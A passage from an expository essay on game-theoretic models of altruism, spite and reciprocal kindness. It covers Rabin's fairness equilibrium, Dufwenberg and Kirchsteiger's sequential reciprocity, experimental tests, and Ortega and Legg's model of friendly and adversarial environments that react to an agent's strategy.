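where α is the same as λ if the social cost is the sum of everybody's costs. The ratio is 2.5 for selfish players and rises to 3 for players who value others' time as much as their own. Ann and Ben can reach that limit. If the lanes take 20 minutes, two full altruists can get stuck at 30 minutes each, three times the best result.

The bound applies to the worst equilibrium, which altruists may not reach. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues derive a guarantee for the best equilibrium that improves with altruism. It starts at no more than twice the lowest possible cost and falls to the lowest cost itself. When each player picks one resource from a set open to all, even the worst equilibrium without randomising improves as everyone becomes more altruistic. Ann and Ben get stuck because each considers only their own next move, and leaving a bad equilibrium starts with a move that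 inconveniences somebody. They could solve this by talking to each other and coordinating their moves.

Spite can also get them out of the bad habit. If the lanes are 8 minutes long, the habit gives each driver an 18-minute trip. A selfish Ann stays put, because switching would take her 20 minutes. An Ann with a λ below −0.2 switches anyway, since doing so adds 2 minutes to her trip and 10 to Ben's. Ben then moves to South Road and both arrive in 10 minutes, even though Ann switched to delay him. In 2007, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou described a related effect, in which malicious drivers on a network leave the ordinary ones better off, and named it the "windfall of malice". In Ann's case the benefit depends on the roads and on Ben's next move, so it is no reason to welcome spiteful drivers in general, but it does show that her motive can't be inferred from the result.

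### When each player serves the other

As λ grows, a player's own payoff matters less relative to the other's. In 1957, the French mathematician Claude Berge proposed an equilibrium for the extreme case, where only the other's payoff counts. In a Berge equilibrium, the others' strategies are jointly best for each player, given what that player does. With two players, it is easy to find by swapping their payoffs and looking for a Nash equilibrium.

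In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives the partner 3 instead of 0, or 5 instead of 1, so mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium. In Game A the beekeeper puts the hives by the fence, and in Game B he keeps them away. These choices are what one would hope for from a friend. But Row, the café owner, can't affect Column's payoff in either game, so she may play D as well as U. If she shuts her terrace, she loses 1 and benefits nobody, but the pair are still in a Berge equilibrium because neither player looks after their own interests.

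In Matching Pennies, swapping the payoffs leaves the players just as opposed. The environment now gains when the agent finds the reward, and the agent gains when it misses, so their best responses cycle in the opposite direction. The only Berge equilibrium is again for both to toss a coin. With three or more players the swap no longer works, and a single action may have to serve two people who want opposite things from it.

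Berge's idea has everyone serving everyone else. It doesn't allow for degrees of friendliness or for neutral or hostile players, so it covers only a small part of the range of attitudes that λ can represent.

### What people's choices reveal

Psychologists have measured something close to λ for decades under the name of social value orientation. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a version in which a person divides money with a stranger six times. Each time she picks a point on a line between two of these four allocations:

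| Allocation that suits | Self | Other |
|---|---|---|
| An altruist | 50 | 100 |
| A prosocial person | 85 | 85 |
| An individualist | 100 | 50 |
| A competitor | 85 | 15 |

The competitor gives up 15 to be further ahead. A person's score is the angle whose tangent is (average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50). People who score above about 57 degrees are classed as altruists, those between about 22 and 57 as prosocial, those between −12 and about 22 as individualists, and those below −12 as competitors. Among 56 people at a European university, who knew that a lottery might turn their choices into real payments, roughly 60 percent were prosocial and 35 percent were individualists, with a handful of competitors. Of 46 who took the test twice, a week apart, 41 stayed in the same class.

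The tangent of the angle would be a person's exact altruism weight, λ, if people chose from a circle of allocations. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) use this conversion to give a respondent at 22.8 degrees a weight of 0.42. But the allocations lie on straight lines, where someone with a fixed λ picks whichever end she prefers. Every λ from 0 to 0.41 therefore produces an angle of 7.8 degrees, and every λ from 0.43 to 1 produces 37.1 degrees. A respondent at 22.8 degrees has stopped partway along at least one line, which someone with a fixed weight has no reason to do.

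She may instead want equal shares. A person who always makes the shares as equal as possible scores 37.5 degrees, almost the same as a person with a λ of 1/2, so Murphy and colleagues added nine items to tell them apart. Or she may not be paying attention. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* confirms that the test is more reliable than its rivals but finds that it sorts random answers unevenly. Someone who marks the middle of every line scores about 23 degrees, just enough to be classified as prosocial.

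Levine estimated weights from behaviour in games instead. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, demands part of $10, and the other either accepts the rest or rejects, in which case neither gets anything. Levine pooled the final rounds of experiments in four countries. About half the proposers demanded around $6, and about 80 percent of those demands succeeded. A fifth demanded around $7 or more, and 65 percent of those succeeded. A player who rejects a demand for $7 gives up $3 to make the proposer lose $7, which takes a λ of −3/7 or lower. To match the observed rejections, Levine needed the middle half of the population to be right at that value. But a proposer with a λ of −3/7 would rather demand $7, for an expected payoff of 3.71 with spite included, than $6, for 3.43. Since only a fifth of proposers demanded that much, a fixed weight can't explain both the demands and the rejections.

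Levine's repair was to let the weight depend on the opponent. Each player has a basic attitude *a*, and his weight on the other's payoff is

(*a* + *k* × the other's *a*) / (1 + *k*)

with *k* around 0.45. A demand for $7 now marks the proposer as spiteful, and even a fairly mild responder will pay to see him get nothing. In Levine's preferred fit, 20 percent of people have an *a* of −0.9, 52 percent have −0.22 and 28 percent have 0.29. He took the last figure from another game, in which some players gave up $1.60 at the final move so that their opponent would get $5.60 more. The fitted population then predicted the earlier moves of that game, where players lost on average about 1.5 cents a game by departing from what the model recommends. For a model of selfish players the loss was 14.5 cents. It was a fair test, because Levine had no numbers left to adjust.

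His population is spiteful enough that the middle group would pay about 22 cents to destroy a dollar of an average stranger's money. By the formula, 80 percent of these people would score as individualists on the six lines, 20 percent as competitors and none as prosocial. Murphy and colleagues found a prosocial majority and hardly any competitors. The samples and the stakes differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a wide gap.

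A better explanation may be that the stranger on the other end of a line has not done anything yet, while the proposer in the ultimatum game has just asked for $7 out of $10. In Levine's model, the responder treats the demand only as evidence of what sort of person the proposer is. A real responder may also mind the demand itself, because the proposer could have asked for $5 instead.

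## Judging kindness by alternatives and intentions

Experimenters can test whether responders object to a demand itself by keeping it fixed and changing the proposer's alternatives. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, used small ultimatum games in which the proposer chose between two offers. One offer always gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2. Responders rejected this offer less often when the proposer had no kinder alternative. Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, had earlier changed the source of the offer and found that responders accepted small amounts more readily from a random device than from a person.

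A responder with a fixed altruism weight λ wouldn't behave like this. She rejects the offer if 2 + 8λ is below zero, which means λ is below −1/4. Neither the other possible offer nor the source of the offer affects her decision. Levine's variable weight can explain part of the pattern, because an offer that the proposer couldn't avoid is no evidence of spite.

In ordinary life, too, people judge an act by its alternatives. *Modelling Kindness* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2018) gives the example of someone whose choice leaves him and another person with 1 each. He is kind if he could have had 3 and left the other with nothing, and unkind if he could have given the other 3 and taken nothing. People also judge an act by what the person expected to follow. A colleague who drives you to the station does you a favour if he thinks you will catch your train. If he knows that no trains are running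 and wants you out of the office, the same lift is unkind.

### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

In an ordinary game, payoffs depend only on what the players do. *Psychological games and sequential rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced psychological games, in which payoffs can also depend on what players believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended the theory and describes a taxi passenger who tips as much as she thinks the driver expects. Her best tip is $2 if she thinks he expects $2, and $5 if she thinks he expects $5. In an equilibrium of such a game, each player's strategy is best given their beliefs, and all these beliefs are correct.

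Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, used this framework to model kindness and showed that payoffs that depend on actions alone cannot capture it. Suppose a man prefers opera, a woman prefers boxing, and both would rather go out together than apart. He expects her to go to the boxing. If he thinks she expects to meet him there, he has no reason to resent her choice, so he goes too. But if he thinks she expects him to be at the opera, he will conclude that she is giving up a shared evening just to spoil his. He may then be angry enough to go to the opera and spoil hers. She does the same thing in both cases, but he strictly prefers boxing in one and opera in the other, so his payoffs must also depend on what he thinks she expects.

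### Rabin's kindness function

Suppose that Column expects Row to play a certain strategy. Each of Column's options then gives Row some payoff, and Column's kindness to Row is

(*u* − *u*e) / (*u*max − *u*min)

Here *u* is the payoff Column's choice gives Row, and *u*max and *u*min are the highest and lowest payoffs Column could have given Row. The equitable payoff, *u*e, is a reference point for what Row could fairly expect. It is the midpoint between Row's highest and lowest payoffs among the Pareto-efficient options, which are those where no other option would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Kindness can range from −1 to 1/2, and Rabin sets it at zero if Column can't affect Row's payoff.

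This is how Column scores when he expects Row to play U:

| | Row gets | Column gets | Column's kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, L | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Game A, R | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Game B, L | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Game B, R | −2 | 1 | −1/2 |

In Game A, R is better than L for both players, so R is the only efficient option and the equitable payoff is 4. The beekeeper gives the orchard owner this payoff by choosing R, so his kindness is (4 − 4)/(4 − 1) = 0. In Game B, L is better for Row and R is better for Column, so both are efficient. The equitable payoff is −0.5, midway between 1 and −2, and the kindness of R is (−2 + 0.5)/(1 + 2) = −1/2.

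Kosoy's ratio, which measures only effects, gave R a score of 1 in Game A and 0 in Game B. Rabin's measure of kindness takes that ratio and subtracts the score the equitable payoff would get (1 in Game A and 1/2 in Game B). This removes credit for help that requires no sacrifice. A beekeeper who would have put his hives by the fence anyway no longer counts as a perfect friend to the orchard, though he would be as unkind as possible if he gave up income to keep his bees off its blossom.

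Rabin's function also handles irrelevant options better than Kosoy's ratio. Under that ratio, the beekeeper in Game B looked fairly friendly once he could also burn down the café and leave Row with −9. If arson gains him nothing, Rabin excludes it from the equitable payoff, so the hives are still unkind. Their score does move from −0.5 to −0.15, because arson still widens the range in the denominator. Absurdly generous options, however, still affect the equitable payoff. If the beekeeper in Game A can sell his house to leave the orchard owner with 31, that option is efficient because nothing else is as good for her. The equitable payoff rises to 17.5, and the beekeeper scores −0.45 even though his bees pollinate her trees.

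Multiplying either player's payoffs by a positive number does not change the score, so the function meets Turner's rescaling condition. In the two-box game, suppose the environment expects the agent to pick box 1. In Matching Pennies, an environment that puts the reward in box 2 scores −1/2. In the coordination version, an environment that puts it in box 1 scores only 0, because it also gains from the match. If the agent tosses a coin, every environment scores 0.

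Rabin's function accounts for Column's beliefs about Row's strategy, but it assumes that Column knows Row's payoffs. A beekeeper who doesn't know that his bees bother anyone therefore gets the same score, −1/2, as one who has watched the customers leave. Rabin expected that allowing for such ignorance would change the results dramatically. The function also doesn't distinguish between harm the beekeeper aims to cause and harm he merely foresees, as causal definitions of intention are meant to do.

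### Friends by expectation

Rabin assumes that people want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. In his model, a player maximises

*U*₁ = *u*₁ + *k*₂(1 + *k*₁)

where *u*₁ is her material payoff, *k*₁ is her kindness to the other player and *k*₂ is how kind she thinks he is being to her. If *k*₂ is positive, she gains by being kind, and if it is negative, she gains by being unkind. The 1 in the brackets doesn't affect her choices. It lowers her total when the other player treats her badly, even if she can do nothing about it. The café owner can't help or harm the beekeeper, so she ends up with −2 from the bees and another −1/2 from resentment.

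In a fairness equilibrium, both players maximise *U* and their beliefs are correct. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5*X*, 3*X*, *X* and 0, the number *X* sets the stakes. If both players expect cooperation, each gives up 2*X* to help the other by cooperating, and each has a kindness of 1/2. Cooperating is then worth 3*X* + 0.75 to a player and defecting is worth 5*X* + 0.25, so both cooperate as long as *X* is below 1/4. If both expect defection, each has a kindness of −1/2, and defecting is the best reply whatever the stakes. When the stakes are low, mutual kindness and mutual hostility are therefore both equilibria of the same game.

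Rabin argued from a similar game that fixed altruism can't produce both outcomes. With the payoffs above, a player needs a λ above 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator but only above 1/4 to cooperate with a defector, so a player who does the first will also do the second. But the argument depends on the payoffs, since a fixed λ of 1/2 made both mutual silence and mutual confession equilibria in the robbers' version of the game.

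Rabin's example of forced cooperation is more convincing. If one player has no option but to cooperate, that player's kindness is zero, and Rabin predicts that the other will always defect. He writes that "you are not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must". A player with a fixed λ above 2/3 would still cooperate.

Kindness in Rabin's model depends on what two players expect of each other, unlike the altruism weight, which is a trait of one player. Two players with identical dispositions can end up as friends or enemies, depending on which they both expect. This makes it harder to tell friend from foe, because whether the other player is friendly depends partly on what he thinks you expect of him.

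The model also leaves out one-sided affection. Rabin proved that in any fairness equilibrium either both players are kind or neither is. With a slightly smoothed kindness function, he also proved that every game has an equilibrium in which neither is kind. This is because someone who maximises her own payoff can be neutral or unkind, but never kind, since kindness always requires a sacrifice. A mother who keeps helping an ungrateful son doesn't fit the model, although Rabin showed how to add some unconditional altruism to the formula.

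Fairness matters less as stakes grow, because Rabin's model limits how much kindness can count but not how large monetary payoffs can get. Rabin thought that most people would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar but accept $1 million out of $10 million. As stakes grow, the fairness equilibria become roughly the same as the Nash equilibria. When stakes are tiny, they are roughly the outcomes in which both players maximize each other's payoffs or both minimize them.

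### When one player moves first

Rabin's theory ignores the order in which people act, yet people often return a favour after seeing it. In *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (2004), Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger let players revise their beliefs and reassess each other's kindness at each step of a game. The two economists proved that their games always have an equilibrium. They measure kindness as *u* − *u*e, without dividing by the range, and multiply its effect by a number *Y* that represents how much a player cares about reciprocity.

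They also changed the rule for which options count towards the equitable payoff. In their 2018 paper, they defend the change with an example in which a firm chooses a wage and a worker sees it before deciding how hard to work. Each cell gives the firm's payoff first.

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| High wage | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Low wage | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both care only about money, the worker makes little effort at any wage, so the firm pays a low one and both get 0. In experiments, however, workers often reward a high wage with high effort. If the firm expects this, it expects the high wage to leave both sides with 1 and the low wage to leave both with 0. Rabin's rule then excludes the low wage as inefficient, so the high wage has a kindness of zero. The worker has no kindness to repay, and the exchange collapses. Rabin had noticed the same problem in a story about two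 business partners. In his model, a partner who is trusted with the profits feels no gratitude, because the other trusted him in order to earn more.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger discard an option only if another is at least as good for both players whatever the other player does, and sometimes better. The low wage is now not discarded, because the firm would make 2 from it if the worker still chose high effort. The worker's equitable payoff is 1/2, and the kindness of the high wage is also 1/2. High effort is then worth 1 + *Y*/2 to the worker and low effort 2 − *Y*/2, so a worker with a *Y* above 1 chooses high effort in return.

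Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's rule also removes an odd jump in Rabin's. Let *p* be the probability the firm assigns to the worker rewarding a high wage. Under Rabin's rule, the firm is kind if *p* is just under one half, because it expects to lose a little. If *p* is just over one half, the firm expects to gain a little, and its kindness drops to zero. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger find this psychologically implausible, pointing out that friends who enjoy our company and expect to benefit from it are still kind to us.

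That argument seems right, but it isn't clear that their definition is consistent with it. In Game A, keeping the hives away from the orchard is worse for both players whatever Row does, so their definition excludes it too, and the beekeeper's kindness is still zero. The firm is kind because its generosity could have left it worse off, a risk the beekeeper doesn't run.

Andrea Isoni and Robert Sugden found a stranger case in 2018. One player can hold, which gives both players 0, or send. If he sends, the other can return, which gives both 1, or keep. Keeping gives the sender 1/2 and the keeper −1/2 in one version, and gives both 1/2 in another. In the second version, sending is better for both players whatever happens next, so holding is wasteful and sending has a kindness of zero. In the first, holding might spare the other player a loss, so it isn't wasteful, and a sender who expects a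 return has a kindness of 1/2. Sending is therefore kinder in the version where it can harm the other player. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger accepted the criticism and now take the lower end of the reference range only from options that are not always worse for the person choosing. This makes the kindness of sending zero in both versions. They say they have come across no other game where the revision matters.

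The need for such repairs shows how much judgments of kindness depend on the reference point. Rabin called the midpoint crude and showed that his general results hold for any equitable payoff strictly between the worst and best efficient payoffs. But changing the equitable payoff can turn a mildly kind act into an unkind one. People also judge fairness by the past, for example by comparing a shop's price with what it used to charge, and a list of current options doesn't include that information.

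### What people reject

Hinz and Nicklisch (2015), in *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, put these ideas to a larger test with twelve small ultimatum games. Their 427 responders, all students, stated whether they would accept each possible offer. Every game included the same offer of 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. These are the results for some of the games in which the proposer had at most one other option:

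| Proposer's other option | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Less than 2 for the responder | 32% |
| 5 for the responder | 57% |
| More for the responder than for the proposer (two games) | 48% and 49% |

Alternatives matter, since the rejection rate rises by 21 percentage points when the proposer could have given the responder 5. But about a third of responders rejected the offer even when the proposer had no choice, or had chosen the better of two bad offers. Under Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, nobody should reject in either case, because the proposer's kindness is zero when there is no alternative and positive when the alternative is worse.

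These responders probably object to getting 2 while someone else gets 8, no matter who is to blame. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) allows for this by multiplying the gap between the two players' payoffs by an intention factor. The factor is 1 if the proposer could have offered more without ending up with less than the responder, and lower if offering more would have left him with less than her. If he could not have offered more, the factor is a number between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. A responder whose number is 1 rejects an unfair share regardless of intentions.

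This also helps explain the last row of the table. By the midpoint rule, a very generous alternative raises the equitable payoff and makes the 8/2 offer look worse, so rejections should have been most common in one of those two games. They were less common than when the alternative gave the responder 5, presumably because few people blame a proposer for not taking the smaller share. Across all twelve games, Falk and Fischbacher's model fitted every choice made by 220 responders, and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's fitted every choice made by 114.

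Neither model predicted rejections well when the proposer had four options. In two of those games about half the responders rejected the 8/2 offer, and in the other three about 60 percent did. Falk and Fischbacher's model implies equal rates in all five, while Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's predicts differences between the wrong games. The comparison is a little unfair to Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, because Hinz and Nicklisch left out its equilibria of mutual hostility. The responders also had little to lose. Only about one pair in ten would be paid, and for only one game, so rejecting 2 points, worth 4 euros, cost a responder about 3 cents on average even if the proposer was certain to make that offer.

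Intentions sometimes seem to hardly matter. Hinz and Nicklisch cite a trust game in which Vittorio Pelligra varied what would happen if the first player did not trust the second, so that trusting was kind in some versions and unkind in others. The second players were equally trustworthy in all of them. They also cite a modified ultimatum game by Nicklisch and Irenaeus Wolff that tested how people punish. In both families of models, the satisfaction of punishing grows in proportion to the damage, so if punishment is cheap enough, people should punish as hard as they can or not at all, but most participants punished only partially.

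None of these choices shows what the players believed, so testing the theory directly requires asking them. Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, asked people what they expected the other player to do and what they thought the other expected of them. The second movers behaved much as Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger predict. So did about 80 percent of first movers, although some of them may have been maximising their own money. The other 20 percent were nearly always kinder than the theory predicts. Outside a laboratory, an observer usually sees only the wage and the worker's effort, and can't tell whether the firm paid well out of generosity or because it expected to profit.

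## An environment that reacts to the agent's strategy

Ortega and Legg define an environment's attitude by whether it reacts to the agent's strategy and whether the reaction helps the agent. The agent can observe both by changing its strategy, even if it can't see what others intend. A neutral environment behaves the same way whatever strategy the agent adopts. A friendly one reacts in ways that raise the agent's payoff, and an adversarial one reacts in ways that lower it.

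### Four bandits

Ortega and Legg introduce the idea with four two-armed bandits, slot machines that repeat the two-box game with arms in place of boxes. One agent tosses a fair coin to choose the arm for each of 1,000 pulls. Another pulls arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500. Both use each arm about equally often, so if a bandit pays them very different amounts, it must be reacting to their strategies.

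A bandit that doesn't react puts the reward on arm 1 with probability 0.4 and on arm 2 with probability 0.6. The table gives the average reward per pull for each bandit under the model, where β is the attitude parameter.

| Bandit | β | Predictable agent, arm 1 | Predictable agent, arm 2 | Predictable agent, overall | Coin tosser, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, neutral | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
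| B, friendly | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| C, adversarial | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| D, very adversarial | −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The coin tosser wins the same amount from all four bandits, so she can't tell from her winnings which one is friendly, but the predictable agent can tell from his. Bandit B pays him on 64 percent of his pulls of arm 1 and 80 percent of his pulls of arm 2. Only one arm pays in each round, so these rates would add up to 100 percent if the bandit ignored him.

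The bandits may have learned an agent's strategy from past experience or by spying. If bandit D could also see each pull before placing the reward, tossing a coin would not protect the agent.

### The objective

In the model, each player has a prior strategy *Q*, which is what it would do without reacting to the other, and a posterior strategy *P*, which is what it does after reacting. The agent chooses an action *x*, the environment chooses an action *z*, and *U*(*x*, *z*) is the agent's payoff. A single quantity then governs both players:

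*J* = E[*U*] − (1/α) *D*(*P*(*x*) ‖ *Q*(*x*)) − (1/β) *D*(*P*(*z*) ‖ *Q*(*z*))

The first term is the agent's expected payoff. *D* is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is the average of log(*P*/*Q*) over the actions, weighted by the probabilities in *P* and using natural logarithms. It is zero if the player keeps to its prior and grows as the player moves away from it. The agent chooses its strategy to maximize *J*, and α determines how easily it can move away from its prior. If α is zero, the agent must keep to its prior.

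If β is positive, the environment also maximizes *J*, so it helps the agent until the penalty for moving further from its prior would outweigh the benefit. If β is negative, the environment minimizes *J*. The minus signs in the last term then cancel, and the environment's departure from its prior adds to *J*, so a foe is also penalized for reacting.

The size of β determines how far the environment moves. When β is near zero, even a small departure is penalized so heavily that the environment barely moves. As β goes to infinity, the environment does whatever is best for the agent, and as β goes to negative infinity, it does whatever is worst for the agent.

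Bandit B has a β of 1. Suppose the agent always pulls arm 1. If the bandit keeps to its prior, the agent's expected reward is 0.4 and the divergence penalty is zero. If the bandit always gives a reward of 1 on that arm, the penalty is log(1/0.4), or 0.92, so *J* is only 0.08. *J* is highest, at 0.52, when the bandit gives the reward with probability 0.64, which carries a penalty of 0.12.

To find the compromise in general, hold the agent's strategy fixed and write *U*(*z*) for the payoff the agent can expect if the environment chooses *z*. At the best point, the environment can't improve *J* by moving a little probability from one action to another. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same for every action it uses:

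*U*(*z*) − (1/β)(log(*P*(*z*)/*Q*(*z*)) + 1) = constant

Solving for *P*(*z*) gives the environment's best response:

*P*(*z*) = *Q*(*z*) exp(β*U*(*z*)) / *N*

Here *N* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent's best response has the same form, with α in place of β. In the two-box game, if the agent picks box 1 with probability *p*, the odds that the environment puts the reward there are its prior odds times exp(β(2*p* − 1)). If the agent tosses a fair coin (*p* = 1/2), the exponent is zero, so every bandit stays at its prior. If the agent always picks box 1 (*p* = 1), bandit B multiplies its prior odds of 2 to 3 by about 2.72, which gives the probability of 0.64 in the table.

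Under this formula, an environment never takes an action to which its prior gives zero probability, however friendly it is. The value of β depends on the units of payoff, because the formula multiplies the two together. If the payoffs are written in cents instead of dollars, the same environment has a β one hundredth the size, and so appears less friendly or hostile. The altruism weight λ also depended on units, but only through the ratio between the two players' scales.

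### One equilibrium with a foe, several with a friend

An equilibrium of the model is a pair of strategies, each the best response to the other. Ortega and Legg prove that at least one always exists. Because each best response changes smoothly with the strategy it responds to, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a pair that stays the same when each strategy is replaced by the best response to the other.

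Ortega and Legg also prove an indifference result. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who randomises gets the same expected payoff from every action she uses. In their model, the environment's actions are equal only after subtracting a penalty for favouring them, so β*U*(*z*) − log(*P*(*z*)/*Q*(*z*)) is the same for every *z* it uses. When bandit B faces an agent who always pulls arm 1, this value is 1 − log(0.64/0.4) for arm 1 and 0 − log(0.36/0.6) for arm 2, both about 0.52.

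With a foe, the minimax theorem applies to *J*, and if both players are penalized for leaving their priors, there is exactly one equilibrium. Suppose bandit C faces an agent whose α is so large that the agent reacts perfectly. The agent picks box 1 with probability 0.30, favouring box 2 just enough to cancel the bandit's prior bias towards that box. The bandit then splits the reward evenly between the boxes, and the agent's expected payoff is one half.

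An agent who knows how bandit C will react could do slightly better than the equilibrium strategy. If it picks box 1 with probability 0.4, the bandit puts the reward there only 45 percent of the time, and the agent gets 0.51. The equilibrium misses this improvement because *J* counts the foe's penalty for deviating from its prior as a gain for the agent, although the agent never receives it. The loss is tiny in this game, but it means that the equilibrium strategy isn't always the best one against an environment that actually observes the agent's strategy and reacts to it.

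With a friend there can be several equilibria, because two friends who each adapt to the other may settle on different things. If the same agent meets bandit B, there are three:

| Agent | Bandit B puts the reward in box 1 | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks box 2 | 20% of the time | 0.80 |
| Always picks box 1 | 64% of the time | 0.64 |
| Picks box 1 with probability 0.70 | 50% of the time | 0.50 |

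The agent prefers the first equilibrium but has no reason to leave the second. There, box 1 contains the reward 64 percent of the time, so switching to box 2 would lower the agent's payoff until the bandit adapted. In the third equilibrium, the agent mixes between the boxes in the one proportion that exactly offsets the bandit's bias, and the bandit's help gains it nothing.

To compute an equilibrium, Ortega and Legg start both players at their priors. In each round, the agent moves the logarithms of its probabilities a small fraction of the way (1 percent in most of their examples) towards its best response, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The environment then does the same against the agent's new strategy. Ordinary gradient methods, which follow the slope of *J*, were numerically brittle, especially with α and β near zero. Jumping straight to the best response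 wouldn't work either, because in the two-box game with even priors, an α of 20 and a β of −20, the agent can switch endlessly between almost always picking box 1 and almost always picking box 2. With a friendly environment, the equilibrium the procedure finds can depend on where the players start.

In the same year, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018) used this kind of objective in games with many steps, in *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*. They wanted computer-game opponents that people can beat, and they used the opponent's β to set the difficulty. At one extreme the opponent is a perfect enemy, at zero it moves at random, and at the other extreme it is a perfect teammate. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that each such game has a single value, whichever player's optimisation comes first. There can still be several equilibria with a friend, because the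 single value is that of the best joint plan, such as box 2 with bandit B, and a pair that has settled on box 1 gets less.

### Risky arms and flipped labels

The choice between several equilibria is one complication with friendly agents. Ortega and Legg found another using a bandit with four arms. Each arm's payoffs followed a bell curve, cut off at the ends and divided into discrete steps. Across the arms, the average payoff rose in equal steps from −0.2 to 0.2 while the standard deviation, or spread, fell from 2 to 1, so the arm with the best average was also the most reliable. They gave the agent an α of 30, which makes it highly rational, and varied the bandit's β from −3 to 3.

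When β was near zero, the agent mostly pulled the arm with the highest average payoff. In an adversarial environment, it divided its pulls among several arms. In a friendly environment, it again favored a single arm, but as β rose it switched to arms with lower average payoffs and more variable payoffs.

The best-response formula explains both changes. If the agent pulls an arm with probability *p* and the payoffs follow an uncut bell curve with standard deviation σ, the bandit shifts the arm's average by β*p*σ². Cutting off the ends of the curve limits this shift. At a β of 1, an arm that the agent always pulls gains 4 if its standard deviation is 2, but only 1 if its standard deviation is 1. The difference of 3 more than makes up for an average that was 0.4 lower. A wide spread means that high payoffs were already fairly likely, so the bandit can make them common with only a small change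 to the payoff distribution. The agent picks the risky arm because the friendly bandit can help it most there, not because it is gambling.

Under the same formula, an agent facing a foe does better by spreading its pulls across the arms. If there are two arms, each with a standard deviation of 1, and β is −1, an agent that always pulls the same arm loses 1 per pull. An agent that divides its pulls evenly loses 0.5 per pull, because the bandit lowers each arm's average by only that amount.

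Ortega, Kim and Lee introduced an earlier version of the model in *Reactive bandits with attitude* (2015). A single continuous parameter, which they called the bandit's attitude, takes the bandit from fully adversarial through neutral to cooperative. They worked out the agent's best long-run strategy exactly for bell-curve payoffs. As the bandit becomes fully adversarial, that strategy becomes the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. They found that as the bandit becomes more cooperative, the best choice moves from arm to arm until only the arm with the widest spread of payoffs is left. They also had an agent learn the parameter from experience. The 2018 model extends the idea to games with finite lists of actions.

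In their other experiment, Ortega and Legg replaced the bandit with a source of data. The agent sorts 25 points on a square grid into two classes by choosing a straight line, and it can randomise over 625 settings of the line. The environment labels the points by choosing its own setting, and the agent's payoff is the number of points that both put in the same class. The agent's prior is uniform, while the environment's prior favours settings that agree with one particular line.

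With an α of 30 and a neutral environment, the agent learned a sharper boundary and made fewer mistakes on points far from it. Ortega and Legg then froze this classifier and attacked it. At a β of −0.1, the environment moved one class towards the agent's boundary. At −1, it flipped the labels, so the classifier got nearly every point wrong. When they let the agent react, with an α of 10, it randomised slightly, which kept the environment from flipping all the labels and much improved the agent's results. With a friendly environment, at a β of 1, the agent and environment settled on a sharp boundary that matched almost every label.

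Payoffs in this game run up to 25 instead of 1. Multiplying a β of −0.1 by that range gives −2.5, a stronger adversarial effect than the "very adversarial" bandit D could have in the two-box game. The units therefore matter in practice, since comparing the two experiments by β alone would put them in the wrong order.

Both experiments are small simulations in which Ortega and Legg set β by hand and computed how such an environment would behave. The results illustrate what their definition implies, but they are not evidence that any real ally or enemy behaves this way.

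### What the prior has to contain

The model depends heavily on the prior strategy, and it isn't obvious what that is for a person or a slot machine. Ortega and Legg interpret it in terms of information. Let *D* be everything that the two players could learn before they act. A player's posterior strategy is what it does after learning a particular *D*, and its prior strategy is the average of its posterior strategies over every *D* it might have learned. The average KL divergence between the two then equals the mutual information between *D* and the player's action, a standard measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The smaller β is, the more the model penalizes the environment for each bit of information about the agent that it uses.

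The bandits don't quite fit this interpretation. Bandit B puts the reward on arm 1 with probability 0.64 against an agent who pulls arm 1, and with probability 0.20 against one who pulls arm 2. If it faces both equally often, the average probability is 0.42, but its prior is 0.40. The two would match if it faced agents of the first kind slightly less often. But then the prior depends on which agents the bandit usually faces, and it should change when that mix of agents changes.

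The agent's own penalty for departing from its prior can also be interpreted in more than one way. When α is small, the penalty keeps the agent close to its prior, so it spreads its choices even in a neutral environment. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, a 2022 paper, describes such an agent as hedging against an imaginary opponent who alters its rewards. In a grid world with water to avoid, the opponent makes the agent's preferred move less rewarding and moves towards the water more rewarding. A larger penalty protects the agent against a stronger opponent but leaves it with a lower value for its objective. An observer therefore can't tell from an agent's random choices whether it is guarding against an adversary or is kept near its prior by the penalty. Ortega and Legg even suggest that an agent trained in a simulator could deliberately treat the real world's differences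 from the simulator as the work of an adversary, and prepare countermeasures.

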